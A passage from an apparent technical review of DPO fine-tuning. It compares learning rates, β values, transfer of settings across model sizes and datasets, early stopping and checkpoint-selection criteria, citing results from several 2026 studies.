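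The preference labels may not match the skill being trained, either. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built four sets of preference pairs from the same mathematics problems, about 3,500 in all. In one set, the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one wrong, and in another the reverse was true. In a third set both solutions were correct, and in the fourth both were wrong. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model on each set, and all four versions scored between 71.9 and 73.0 percent on mathematics, compared with about 71.1 percent for the original model.

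Even training the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones improved its mathematics a little. On held-out pairs from that set, preferring the wrong answer would count as a success, so neither loss nor accuracy on them would measure mathematical skill. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Consistent with this, training on 5,000 pairs picked for a large gap in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable way to pick them was by whether each step followed from the one before.

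### Chat and other skills favour different settings

The best setting depends on what the developer wants to improve. The table lists the learning rate and β that gave each Qwen3 model in Mahadik and colleagues' study its highest average score.

| Model size | All eleven benchmarks | Chat | Fixed-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
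| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 8B | 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 |

The best learning rate for the fixed-answer benchmarks was five times the best rate for chat at 4 billion parameters, and ten times at 8 and 14 billion. Many of the best values found, including every β of 0.01, were at the edge of the tested range, so the true best settings may be outside it.

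In this study, the larger models needed gentler training for chat, which is surprising because long or strong DPO training raised chat scores at the expense of other skills in several of the earlier examples. Olmo 3's results fit the new finding, since its AlpacaEval scores peaked while its AIME scores were still rising. These pairs may teach habits that help the model solve problems but are annoying in conversation when overdone, though the study doesn't test this.

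Mahadik and colleagues recommend using several chat benchmarks when the goal is better conversation, and then checking other skills one by one. The chat benchmarks mostly agreed about which settings were best, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size. The fixed-answer benchmarks agreed much less, with averages between −0.10 and 0.27. Some pairs of these benchmarks ranked the settings in nearly opposite orders, so a setting with a good average score can still damage one skill.

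Even chat benchmarks sometimes disagree. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AlpacaEval ranked the settings differently from the other three benchmarks, which agreed closely with one another. AlpacaEval was the only one that took the judge's preference from a single token, without a written explanation. Mahadik and colleagues suggest this might explain the difference, but they didn't test it.

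The main results use a Qwen model to judge other Qwen models, and it might favour answers written in its own family's style. To check this, the researchers repeated the chat evaluation with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge. For models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the two judges' overall rankings of the nine shared settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. A bias peculiar to one judge is therefore unlikely to explain these rankings, but both judges could share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. For the smallest model, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers differed too little for either judge to rank them reliably.

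### Settings that don't carry over

Tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a larger one, which would save a lot of computing power, often failed in this study. The best overall learning rate rose from 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.6 billion parameters to 8 × 10⁻⁶ at 1.7 billion, then fell to 4 × 10⁻⁷ at 14 billion. Among the nine shared settings, the best one for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst for the 4-billion one, with a regret of 0.997. The best one for the 0.6-billion-parameter model did much better at 8 billion, with a regret of 0.287, although the jump in size was far larger.

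Moving the best setting from 4 to 14 billion parameters also gave a higher regret (0.784) than moving it from 14 to 4 billion (0.251). Settings didn't carry over reliably between model families either. The overall rankings for Qwen and Llama models of similar size had a correlation of 0.67 for the smallest pair, but −0.67 and −0.40 for the two larger pairs. Because the study included only three Llama models, from two different releases, the results don't show whether Llama's best learning rate follows the same pattern with size.

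To test the effect of the data, Mahadik and colleagues replaced the Olmo 3 pairs with 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and reran the nine shared settings on every Qwen model, using the same SFT models and benchmarks. The next table shows the overall regret from choosing the best setting on one dataset and using it on the other.

| Model size | Olmo 3 pairs to UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback to Olmo 3 pairs |
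|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst on the other, so copying a recipe to new data is risky. The cause may be the number of updates rather than the content of the pairs. An epoch of UltraFeedback took about 469 updates, less than a quarter as many as an epoch of the Olmo 3 pairs. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best shared learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶ on UltraFeedback and 10⁻⁶ on the Olmo 3 pairs. Multiplying each rate by the number of updates gives nearly the same result, 0.0019 for UltraFeedback and 0.0020 for the Olmo 3 pairs.

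The best amount of training may therefore have been about the same for both datasets. The match could be a coincidence, because both learning rates were at the edge of the shared grid, and at 4 billion parameters the products differ by a factor of two. The best β also rose from 0.01 to 0.04 at these sizes, which the number of updates doesn't obviously explain. Running UltraFeedback for four epochs, or the Olmo 3 pairs for a quarter of one, would help separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect of the content.

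### Judging a run from its first third

Trying every setting on the target model takes a lot of compute, but most of the runs can be stopped early. After 600 updates, or about 30 percent of a run on the Olmo 3 pairs, the overall ranking of settings already resembled the final one, with rank correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 for the five Qwen models in order of size. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led at that point also finished best. For two of the three Llama models, the setting that finished best was already ahead after about 20 percent of training.

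These figures come from the first part of full-length runs, in which the learning rate was still at 78 percent of its peak after 600 updates. Because the rate is highest early on, those updates account for about 45 percent of the learning rate summed over the full run. A developer who wants to use the result should set the learning rate schedule for a full run and stop training early.

Mahadik and colleagues used about 165 GPU-hours for each of the 17 settings they tried at 14 billion parameters. Training all 17 for the first 30 percent and finishing only the best four would have taken less than half the total GPU time, not counting evaluation. It makes sense to keep several candidates at this size because the early ranking was less accurate than for the smaller models.

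Stopping even earlier is risky. With UltraFeedback, the correlation between early and final chat rankings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was only 0.08 after 96 updates, about a fifth of the run, but rose to 0.72 after 144 updates.

They also used the recorded results to simulate several search algorithms. With enough time for about 16 full runs, a method that predicts good settings from completed runs beat random search under all four ways of estimating results for untested settings. With time for only two runs, no method did detectably better than random search. A developer with a small budget may gain more from stopping poor runs early than from using a better search algorithm.

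### Other rules for picking a checkpoint

Mahadik and colleagues compared settings at the end of training, so their results don't directly show how to choose a checkpoint within a run. β is constant within a run, so one objection to using held-out loss doesn't apply to that choice.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the model with the lowest held-out loss as the best. It uses 1,573 of its 2,573 validation pairs to monitor training and keeps the other 1,000 for comparing settings afterwards. Using separate pairs for these two decisions reduces the inflation from repeated selection, but the model with the lowest loss may still not give the best answers.

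Within a single run, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss can differ from the one with the highest benchmark accuracy. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement*, held-out loss was lowest at around update 600 for all three versions of the training data. Accuracy on four agent benchmarks also peaked there for one version, but it was highest at update 1,396 for the other two. These runs appear to be SFT, so they only show that the problem isn't unique to DPO.

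In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026) use accuracy on held-out pairs instead. They count a pair as correct if training has raised the chosen response's log-probability per token by more than the rejected one's, and keep the checkpoint with the most correct pairs. They reserve a quarter of each training source for this and a separate tenth of the whole dataset for the final evaluation. The measure doesn't depend on β and gives confident mistakes no extra weight, but it doesn't show whether both responses became less likely. It suits their purpose of working out how much each data source contributes by comparing the probabilities of fixed responses, but is less suitable for a developer who cares about what the model writes.

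Mahadik and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt pair accuracy as a guide to choosing settings, although they measured it on training pairs. When they compared learning rates at the same β, the correlation between accuracy and the overall ranking was 0.95 and 1.00 for the two smallest Qwen models, but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 for the three larger ones. A developer who had checked the method only on small models would have trusted it too much.

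The customer-service study recommends monitoring the chosen response's log-ratio. Across its 16 settings, whether the log-ratio was positive was a better indicator of a checkpoint's quality than the margin or accuracy. That fits the experiments in which keeping the chosen response's probability high helped with reasoning. But Zephyr's chat scores rose while its chosen responses became much less likely, and Yuan's financial model lost its routing skill while the likelihood of its chosen responses hardly changed. The log-ratio can serve as a warning, particularly for tasks with correct answers, but it can't replace testing the skills themselves.

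Lee and colleagues train until the loss converges, then keep the best-performing checkpoint from just before that point to limit over-optimization. They report a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and a β of 0.2, but not how they measured performance or decided that the loss had converged. The convergence criterion matters because DPO's gradient never reaches zero, and a loss curve can flatten simply because the learning rate has become very small.

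The missing measure also makes their results harder to interpret. Training on their four sets of mathematics pairs improved the model by only 0.8 to 1.9 points. If they picked checkpoints by their scores on the test benchmarks, each trained model had several chances to score well, while the original model had one. Luck could then explain part of the improvement, including that from pairs in which the wrong answer was preferred.
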